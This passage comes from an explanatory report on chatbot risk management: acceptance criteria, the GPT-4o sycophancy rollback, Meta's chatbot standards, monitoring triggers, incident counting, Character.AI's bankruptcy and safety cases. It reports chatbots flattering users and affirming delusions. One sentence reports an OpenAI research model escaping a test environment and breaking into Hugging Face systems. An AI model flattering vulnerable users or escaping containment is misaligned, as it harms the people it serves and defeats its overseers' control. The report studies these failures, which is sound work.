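| The most exposed users' risk of death is below 1 in 10,000 a year at the top of the range | The range is too wide to show this | No |
| Wren affirms the delusion in at most 2 of 20 two-month scripts | 7 of 20, down from 13 | No |
| The classifier flags at least 16 of 20 scripts by the third day | 17 of 20 | Yes |
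| Wren doubts a real danger no more often than the current version | 12 of 50 conversations, up from 5 | No |

Stopping the whole update would leave users with the current version, which affirms delusions more often. The head of product safety therefore releases the memory and classifier changes but holds back the new router, which made Wren more likely to dismiss stalking victims. Until it meets the first two criteria, Wren also turns off memory for any user the classifier flags. The head of product safety can make this decision without the product team's agreement, and she records her reasons in the hazard log.

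ISO 14971 also requires a judgement on the overall residual risk. Some industries allow a greater risk in one place if an equal or larger reduction elsewhere offsets it. Under such a rule, the company could have released the router to protect deluded users even though it increased the risk to women in danger, but the separate criterion for real dangers prevents this.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

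In April 2025, OpenAI decided to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. It had encouraging numbers but no test for sycophancy, the hazard that mattered. OpenAI published a short explanation within days, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

#### What changed in training

In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

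Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The memory feature also made it worse in some cases.

#### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Based on their ratings, preferences and usage patterns, these users seemed to like the update.

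Expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, were less comfortable. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users.

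OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

#### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

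In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised changes to training, more user testing before release, and more control over ChatGPT's personality. It didn't mention the expert testers. In the second, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative warnings even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

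#### What a criterion and a veto would have changed

If OpenAI had set a rule beforehand that no update may affirm delusions more often than the current version, it would have had to test the update to show that it passed. The test would probably have caught the problem, and waiting for it would have done users little harm, because they already had a version that worked better.

A named person with the authority to stop the release could have treated the testers' unease as a reason to investigate why the model felt wrong. A day spent reading long conversations might have revealed the answer. In its accounts, OpenAI attributes the decision to "we", so it is hard to tell whether anyone was responsible for blocking the release if necessary.

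Either safeguard could have failed. A criterion covers only the hazards someone thought to include. If OpenAI's rule had been "good offline results and satisfied users", the update would have passed. The person in charge could also have looked at the same evidence and released the update anyway. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that stopped for every such complaint would release very little. The most useful rule would probably have been to count a missing test for a known hazard as a failure.

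OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026, when it released GPT-5.6 despite the model's lower self-harm score with simulated users. As in 2025, it gave good results with real users more weight than a warning from another source, which is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 commitment. The decision may have been right, but a threshold published in advance would have let outsiders judge whether a score of 90.1% was good enough.

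### Meta's content standards

Meta's written criteria for its chatbots were themselves the problem. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in an article that Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, which was more than 200 pages long, defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

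The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They permitted comments on a child's attractiveness but barred describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to produce false information if it added a disclaimer that the information was untrue. For example, it could write an article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection.

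Meta's document said that its examples weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". They marked the worst behaviour that Meta would tolerate, which made the document an acceptance criterion in the ordinary sense. Anyone checking a chatbot against it could have passed a romantic conversation with a child, and a high compliance score would have hidden the harm.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed and called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters questioned, and it declined to share the new version.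 Business Insider later obtained revised guidelines for contractors, which aimed to prevent child sexual exploitation and conversations unsuitable for children, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*.

If the passages were a mistake, as Meta says, three departments failed to notice or correct it. A rule tied to harm would have made the mistake harder to miss, because reviewers would have had to explain why a romantic conversation with an eight-year-old was an acceptable risk. Consulting child psychologists and parents would also have helped. Writing the criteria down did at least allow people to object to a specific sentence, and Meta to delete it, once the criteria became public.

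Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta suggest that some staff objected to the companion chatbots before and after their release in early 2024. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, describes the messages. In January 2024, the head of child safety policy wrote that letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors was not "advisable or defensible". In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

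The filing contains no messages by Zuckerberg, and Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking". He said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage chatbots for romance. But if the employee's account is accurate, the safety staff could recommend a control but could not delay the product until it was ready.

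Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, about 19 months after that message. Mosseri and Wang (2025) explained in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that the controls would let parents turn off one-to-one chats with the characters. In January 2026, before the controls had arrived, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to limit how its chatbots interact with children, among other changes, and Meta said it would appeal (Newsday, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026).

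## Monitoring after release

At the rates in the earlier worked example, about three of Wren's users would suffer serious harm from the delusion hazard every two years. No test with a few hundred people would reveal a harm that rare, so Wren's maker can learn about it only from real use. People also find new uses for a chatbot, and the company keeps updating the model, so a risk estimate that was right at launch can soon be wrong.

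Waiting for injuries would be too slow. Even if an update doubled the risk, there would be an almost even chance of no serious case in the first three months, and a hospital that treated one would have no particular reason to tell Wren's maker. The company therefore has to look for earlier signs and decide in advance how to respond to them.

### Warning signs and triggers

| Term | Meaning | Example | What the company does |
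|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A report from anyone that the product behaved badly or did harm | A sister writes that Wren keeps agreeing with her brother | Replies, asks permission to read the conversations, and checks for an incident or near miss |
| Near miss | A hazardous situation that could have led to harm but didn't | Wren helps the man plan to confront a neighbour, who turns out to be away | Investigates it as thoroughly as an incident |
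| Incident | An event in which someone came to harm and the product may have contributed | He loses his job after weeks of poor sleep | Saves the records, notes the model version, looks for the cause, and tells the authorities where the law requires it |
| Signal | A pattern that suggests a new hazard or a higher risk than estimated | Complaints like the sister's rise from two to nine a month after an update | Checks whether the pattern is real and revises the risk estimate |
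| Trigger | A threshold, set in advance, at which the company must take a particular action | Wren fails too many scripts in its monthly test | Takes the action at once and investigates afterwards |

The company should record an incident even if it can't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because a single case almost never provides that proof.

Triggers based on tests have to allow for chance. Wren 3.4 affirmed the delusion in 7 of 20 scripts, or 35%. If the company repeated the test every month with a trigger at 8 affirmations, an unchanged Wren would set off a false alarm in about 40% of months. A trigger at 12 would cut false alarms to 2%, but if the true rate rose to 50%, the test would detect the rise only a quarter of the time. With 200 scripts and a trigger at 85, false alarms would stay at about 2%, and the test would almost always detect the same rise.

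Wren's maker might set these triggers:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Wren affirms the delusion in 85 or more of 200 monthly scripts | Restore the previous model within a day |
| Memory presents an accusation as fact in two users' conversations in a month | Turn off memory for everyone until the company has fixed the cause |
| The classifier stops working for four hours | Turn off memory and personas until it works again |
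| A death or serious injury to which Wren may have contributed | The head of product safety decides within a day whether to restrict or withdraw a feature |
| Serious incidents continue after those restrictions | Withdraw Wren |

On 29 October 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators, the companion chatbot platform Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s from 24 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It kept other features, including Stories, in which teenagers set up scenes between chatbots. The Kentucky Attorney General objected to Stories, alleging that it included explicit and romantic material. When a company withdraws a feature, it should therefore check whether its other features expose users to the same hazard.

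Withdrawing a chatbot persona can also do harm. One of the real cases behind the simulated-user research involved a man who believed a company had killed the chatbot he loved. Unless people are in immediate danger, a company should warn users before removing a persona and tell them where to find support.

### When an update reopens the hazard log

A sensible rule is to reopen an entry whenever a change could alter a step between the hazard and the harm, weaken a control, or make the evidence out of date.

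| Change | What the company reopens |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version from the supplier | Every entry, with all the tests repeated |
| A new system prompt or persona | Every entry that depends on how Wren talks to people, including the delusion hazard |
| A change to memory, the router or a classifier | Every entry that lists that part as a cause or a control |
| A new country, language or age group | The scope statement, then the estimates of likelihood and severity |
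| A new colour for the menu | Nothing, but someone records why |

The company can release an urgent fix before this work is complete, as long as it sets a date for finishing the work. It should also reopen entries even when the product hasn't changed, for example after a signal or a serious incident at a competitor.

The company that makes Wren licenses the model from a supplier, which could change or retire a version without asking. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of any change and to keep the old version available long enough for the company to run the same tests on both. Otherwise, the company may have no earlier version to restore when a rollback trigger is met.

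### Medicines, medical devices and the Yellow Card

Drug trials typically involve at most a few thousand people, so a side effect that harms one patient in 50,000 will usually appear only after approval. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions. In the UK, patients, families and health workers can send them to the Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines regulator, the MHRA. They need only suspect that the medicine caused the reaction.

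Analysts then look for reactions that turn up unusually often in reports about one medicine. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (a / A) / (b / B)

Reports about different products can be compared by dividing the share of one product's reports that mention a particular reaction by the share of reports about all other products that mention it. If 40 of 400 reports about one chatbot mentioned delusions, compared with 60 of 2,000 about the others, the ratio would be 10% divided by 3%, or about 3.3, which would be a signal to investigate. The calculation doesn't require the number of users, which outsiders rarely know. But press coverage can distort it, because families who have read about delusions and a particular chatbot are more likely to report that combination.

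ISO 14971 also requires medical device makers to monitor their own products. If a manufacturer finds a new hazard or a risk that is no longer acceptable, it may have to correct devices already in use, warn users or recall the product.

In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues proposed adapting the Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms linked to AI. They argue that clinicians see the patients but not how the model works, developers have the conversations but lack clinical expertise, and regulators can enforce rules but have no signal to act on. Clinicians would detect and report cases, researchers and developers would use the reports to find causes and fix models, and regulators would check the fixes. Users and their families would also be able to report harmful behaviour to the developer.

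Doctors would ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs and alcohol. For the man with the headlights, a report might record which assistant he used, how late at night he used it, whether it affected his decisions, and what happened when he stopped. If a reaction fades after a patient stops taking a drug, doctors count that as evidence that the drug caused it. The same evidence would be weaker for a chatbot, because he would probably start treatment and begin sleeping again at about the time he stopped using it.

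The scheme would also need an agreed definition of a case, since people use "AI psychosis" loosely. Reports would have to include dates because, unlike a tablet with fixed ingredients, the man's assistant might have changed several times in his two months of use.

### Why incident counts mislead

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with public databases of AI incidents. These databases draw mostly on news reports, so a rising count could mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

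Their method starts with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. In their main example, they ask in how many conversations per year a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour or fails to discourage them. For the delusion hazard, Wren's maker could ask how many users who return to one suspicion on ten or more days have it affirmed by Wren each quarter.

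The researchers searched two databases for matches and then made their own estimates from usage figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms counted in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD's monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
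| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Almost all of the increase in the second row comes from two composite stories about a general problem, so it has little to do with injuries. One of the two was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Both of the 2024 entries in the AI Incident Database concerned individual suicides. Of the 12 entries in 2025, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests in which nobody was at risk, and three were composite stories, including the two behind the increase. The OECD's monitor also had many duplicates, partly because it can treat articles that appear more than four days apart as separate events.

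Databases also miss most harms. A harm has to pass six stages to enter one: somebody detects it, links it to AI, records it and discloses it, the database picks it up, and it fits the database's definition. If half of all cases got through each stage, only one in 64 would reach the database. If publicity then raised the share to 80% at the linking and disclosure stages, the count would be more than two and a half times as high, even if the number of people harmed stayed the same. Dramatic events that happen to English speakers pass these stages most easily, while a man who slowly loses his sleep and his job probably wouldn't appear in the database.

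The researchers estimate that the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%, while the number of such conversations rose by about two thirds. They call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that each use has become safer while more people are exposed. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate a 59% chance that this label is correct, a 10% chance that the harm per conversation was rising, and a 32% chance that the data are inconclusive.

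The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is probably much too high. It applies failure rates from OpenAI's tests to ordinary use, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong. The researchers also applied OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users to both years and to every company's chatbot, so their measure of exposure mostly tracks user growth. They argue that a trend can still be right if such errors stay constant, but nobody knows whether these errors did. A company with its own conversation records could replace most of these assumptions with measurements.

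### A monitored chatbot for Parkinson's disease

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) studied jAImes, a free German chatbot that answers questions from a library of 221 documents. The study analysed all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of public use, starting the day after the chatbot's launch in November 2025.

A separate AI model rated every conversation. It rated 88.6% good, 11% partly adequate and 0.4% inadequate, and flagged 212 for review. Adding conversations that had received negative feedback brought the total to 224. A team member read them all and passed 45 to two neurologists with no ties to the developer or the foundation that runs the chatbot. The neurologists confirmed five critical events.

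Three of the five involved users with explicit suicidal thoughts. In two, the chatbot gave emergency contacts but otherwise handled the crisis poorly. In the third, a user expressed suicidal thoughts soon after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts, although its instructions called for an emergency response.

The neurologists also read 100 conversations drawn at random from those the AI model had rated good. Four of them (4%, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 9.8%) contained critical errors, all about medication, including an unsuitable drug recommendation for dementia. At that rate, the 1,803 conversations rated good would include about 72 with critical errors (range 29 to 177), compared with the five found through the flags. Without the random sample, the team would not have known that its automated check missed so many.

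The chatbot's own operators ran this evaluation. Its developer and the foundation's president are among the authors, but neither judged individual conversations. The chatbot had no formal safety validation before launch, and the team acknowledges that monitoring can't make up for that. The AI model rated the conversations only after the 129 days had ended, too late for anyone to use the ratings to help the suicidal user. The team then strengthened the crisis instructions, and the chatbot passed when they repeated that conversation. But they had also replaced other parts of the system, so the 4% miss rate applies to a version that no longer exists.

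Wren's maker could copy the random sample, but for the delusion hazard it would need a unit of review other than the single conversation. Half of the Parkinson's conversations had no more than two messages, and the chatbot kept no identifiers that could link one session to another, so a reviewer could have read every conversation the man had without noticing that they came from the same person.

### Reviewers, families and the police

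If a reviewer finds someone in danger, the company has to decide whom to tell. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company makes that decision for ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained reviewers read it in context, including earlier behaviour. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
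4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI said in April 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could receive a notification, much as a teenager's parents already can. The company published the criteria amid mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials, but did not name a case that prompted them.

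OpenAI keeps its criterion for reporting users to the police flexible because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. This lets reviewers act on a pattern, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how serious a case must be before OpenAI reports it. OpenAI gave no figures for how many people it reports or how often its reports are mistaken.

The man with the headlights probably wouldn't meet the criterion for contacting the police until he threatened a neighbour. Contacting them earlier could make things worse, since officers at his door might seem to confirm that people are watching him. A message to his sister would be better, but he would have to name her as a contact before he began to distrust the people around him.

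Monitoring depends on strangers reading intimate conversations. If people expect that, some will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the company will lose the warning and the chance to help. Lange and colleagues considered this after the missed crisis and kept their chatbot anonymous, accepting that they could never contact a user in danger.

A company can limit the intrusion by removing names from the random samples it uses for statistics and identifying a user only when someone may be in danger. Deleting conversations quickly would also help, but the delusion hazard takes two months to develop, so the early conversations would be gone by then. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest secure logs that investigators could examine after a serious event, like a flight recorder, and acknowledge the privacy problem. For Wren, a compromise might be to delete the text after a week and keep only a count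 of the days when a user returned to the same suspicion. Investigators would then lose the exact words they would need to find the cause.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Its chief executive also cited legal and regulatory problems (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The platform stayed open while the company looked for a buyer.

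Earlier in the year, Character.AI had outlined stronger oversight of conversations (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). When it went bankrupt, some of the results of its monitoring were put up for sale. The data on offer included the risk scores of flagged users, along with chats in which people had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). One such character had assured testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

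In October, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court for safety and privacy protections in any sale of Character.AI's assets, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). By late November, 42 opposed the terms of the sale. It then covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Constantin reports that they objected because the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy. The company argued that the policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

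*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November, won the platform and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Adults' chat histories will move with the platform so that users can keep their characters, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. Disney won a permanent licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

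If the court approves the sale, the new owner will take over the monitoring. It has announced that it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but that promise is weaker than a condition of sale would be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that the technology will probably remain in use through Disney's licence, and anyone who builds a new chatbot with it would need to know what went wrong in the old one.

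Privacy and safety conflict here too. Without the risk scores, the buyer might not recognise a suicidal user who returns in January, but the scores would also give it a list of vulnerable people. The court could let the buyer use the scores only to protect those users. The hazard log and the incident reports, with names removed, could go to the buyer, licensees and an independent body that would keep them if the platform closed.

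A company that is running out of money may also cut its reviewers before it files for bankruptcy. Wren's maker could set aside enough money for six months of monitoring. Having to draw on that reserve would be another trigger, requiring the company to turn off memory and personas and start planning an orderly closure.

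## Safety cases and independent review

The company has a scope statement, a hazard log, test results, acceptance criteria and a list of triggers when it releases Wren 3.4. A reader could study all of them and still not know why the company considers the delusion hazard under control. A safety case provides that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear industry and military aviation have both used safety cases.

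### The parts of a safety case

In the University of York doctoral thesis *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab (2025) describes claims, arguments and evidence as the main elements of a safety case. A case also needs a context, because no product is safe in every setting, and it often relies on assumptions.

| Part | What it does | Example for Wren |
|---|---|---|
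| Claim | States what has to be true | Wren notices a repeated suspicion before it can grow |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | A flag by the third day matters because Wren then turns off memory for that user |
| Evidence | Supports the claim | The classifier flagged 17 of 20 two-month scripts by the third day |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes for granted | Real users give hints at least as clear as those in the scripts |
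| Context | Limits where the claim applies | Wren 3.4, adults, text conversations, UK and Ireland |

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at York developed because written cases had become too long to manage. The main claim goes at the top and branches into smaller claims, and each branch should end in evidence. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has left undeveloped.

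A table of scores contains only evidence. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, also describes the tests and safeguards, but readers mostly have to work out for themselves what the results mean for a particular use. For example, if OpenAI had used a safety case to justify releasing GPT-5.6, it would have had to argue that its trial with real users was better evidence than the model's lower self-harm score with simulated users.

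### A safety case for the delusion hazard

The top claim for Wren might be that when adults in the UK and Ireland use Wren 3.4 by text, the risk that it worsens a delusion is acceptable for them and for the people around them. The argument is that the claim holds if the team has found the ways Wren could worsen a delusion, the controls work, the remaining risk meets the criteria, and the company would notice a change.

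| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakest point | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard coverage: the team has found the main ways Wren could affirm a growing delusion | 52 completed STPA entries; simulated users; interviews with two psychiatrists | The entries cover only the team's own diagram | A real case with a cause missing from the log |
| Controls: they stop most delusions from being reinforced | Wren affirms the delusion in 7 of 20 scripts; the classifier flags 17 of 20 | Nobody has tested the controls together | Wren agrees most with the users its classifier misses |
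| Residual risk: the most exposed users' risk of death is below 1 in 10,000 a year | An estimate with a very wide range | Nobody knows how often affirmation leads to serious harm | A study that puts the risk above the limit |
| Monitoring: the company would detect a rise in risk in time to act | 200 scripts a month; complaints; random samples of conversations | The scripts may not resemble new kinds of use | A serious incident after weeks with no trigger |

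Writing out the argument forces the team to consider how its results combine. Wren affirms the delusion in 35% of scripts, and the classifier misses 15%. If these failures are independent, both occur in about 5% of scripts (0.35 × 0.15). If Wren affirms the delusion in every script that the classifier misses, both occur in 15%. The failures could easily coincide, because the same innocent-looking messages might cause both. The team can find out by checking whether the same scripts failed both tests. It also has to test whether turning off memory stops Wren from agreeing with the users the classifier does flag.

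The residual-risk claim has no adequate support, so the top claim fails for now. The head of product safety could defend a narrower claim, that Wren 3.4 affirms delusions less often than the previous version, which affirmed them in 13 of 20 scripts. But even this is uncertain, because if the two versions were equally likely to affirm delusions, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear in either direction about 11% of the time. The 200 monthly scripts should give a clearer answer.

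OpenAI's October 2025 figures would fit into different parts of a similar safety case for ChatGPT. The fall in poor responses is evidence of how well a control works, the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania helps estimate exposure, and the level of agreement among clinicians affects how much weight the other results deserve.

### Health software in England

Makers of health software in England already have to produce safety cases. The standard DCB0129 requires them to run a proportionate risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes this as a legal requirement. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires organisations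 that adopt the software to also assess its risks.

Suppliers have to submit a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* specifies that the log must track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or timestamps. The NHS definition of harm includes psychological trauma, so such a log could include the delusion hazard.

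The manufacturer must share the safety case report with the organisation that deploys the software. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, the report also lists any controls that the manufacturer has passed on to that organisation. A hospital therefore knows what its own staff have to do, and its clinicians can challenge the manufacturer's reasoning. Nobody does this for a person who downloads Wren at home. The standards apply to technology for health and care services, so they would not normally cover a general-purpose assistant that people choose for themselves.

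NHS England has been reviewing both standards, partly to take account of AI. Its consultation asked whether to replace them with other standards and whether they should apply to medical devices, according to the health technology news site HTN.

#### From failures to a safety case

Aftab's thesis shows how safety cases could be built for chatbots and voice agents that talk to patients. He began with a taxonomy of failures covering software, hardware, users and their surroundings. He used it to analyse hazards, turned the results into safety requirements, built safety cases from those requirements, and then interviewed stakeholders.

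One of his examples is an agent that gives insulin doses to people with gestational diabetes, which develops in pregnancy. Its hazard log includes giving the wrong dose and failing to give a dose. Each hazard needs its own argument, because an agent that refuses to answer whenever it is unsure would avoid giving wrong doses but would also fail to give some that patients need. Wren's maker faces a similar conflict, since making Wren less likely to affirm a delusion could make it more likely to dismiss a real danger.

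The main case study is Hinata, an agent used in NHS hospitals. Aftab asked what would happen if each piece of information passed between its parts was missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. He then set requirements for the whole system, for the model that interprets patients' words, and for that model's data. The safety case follows one hazard through all three levels. It also includes separate arguments that the evidence can be trusted, for example that the data on cataract symptoms are good enough. OpenAI's figures on agreement between clinicians would belong in this kind of argument.

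The people he interviewed found the hazards realistic and the safety case useful for governance, trust and communication. This is evidence that a safety case helps people understand a system, but not that it prevents injuries. The method would also be harder to apply to Wren, because an insulin dose is right or wrong, while the best reply to a man who suspects his neighbours depends on facts Wren can't check.

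### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in autumn 2026, after one of its research models escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which set out early guidelines for large training runs. The paper described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

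On 18 November, OpenAI described its wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. After release, OpenAI's investigators look for cyberattacks, biological weapons work, attempts to copy the model, and misbehaviour by the model.

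These reviews could in principle cover any danger, but OpenAI's published documents give no sign that its safety cases extend to everyday harms such as worsening a delusion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its formal risk process to catastrophic and systemic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to worsening a delusion, but a chatbot that agrees with a man's delusion about headlights isn't obviously manipulating him.

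A safety case about users' delusions would probably be easier to write, in some respects, than one about a model escaping human control. OpenAI has clinicians, real conversations and years of experience with the product to draw on, whereas a case about escape has to deal with events that have rarely or never happened.

### Paperwork and the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official inquiry, explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

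The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had already written a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave found that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

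The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so the people involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by reasoning that hundreds of millions of people use its product and nearly all of them are fine. It can also produce paperwork far more cheaply than BAE could, since AI models can draft much of it.

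Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a rail crash, had described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

One practical check on a company's safety cases is whether the analysis has ever changed the product, as it did when Wren's maker held back the new router. A company that has written ten safety cases and never delayed, altered or withdrawn anything as a result is probably writing them as a formality.

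### Arguing towards the wanted answer

A company usually starts writing a safety case when it already wants to release the product, so its staff have a reason to look for supporting evidence. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) gives this as one reason AI risk assessments fail. Most assessments ask staff to score how likely and how harmful each problem would be, with little guidance on how to do it. People tend to be optimistic, to stay close to the first estimate they hear, and to favour evidence for what they already believe. A high score may also delay the launch or require more spending, which gives staff another reason to choose a low one.

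Small concessions can also add up, until a result that would once have stopped a release seems normal.

Murphy and Matthews propose replacing broad judgements with 64 observable factors. Assessors would check whether anyone has tested for bias, which groups the system affects, and how often biased decisions have occurred, rather than guess how likely they are. For the delusion hazard, a team could check whether the chatbot's memory stores accusations, how many users return to the same suspicion, and whether anyone has tested conversations that last for weeks.

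These questions are easier to audit than a guess, but someone still has to choose and weight the factors. The method also adds the scores together, so thorough documentation could offset a dangerous memory feature. The factors would work better as evidence within a safety case, where each has to support a particular claim.

Wren's maker could also appoint someone to try to refute the safety case. That person would decide before the tests begin which findings would count against each claim, and would report outside the product team. The company would still have an interest in the result, but at least one employee would have a reason to look for problems.

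### Delay and false precision

Formal review can delay improvements as well as dangerous releases. In the earlier example of an assistant with one billion users, retraining prevented about 4.5 cases of serious harm a week, so a four-week review before the release would result in about 18 more cases.

The exception for urgent fixes should therefore also cover the safety case. Avoiding delay is a much weaker reason to skip the review of a new persona or image feature, because waiting leaves users no worse off than before.

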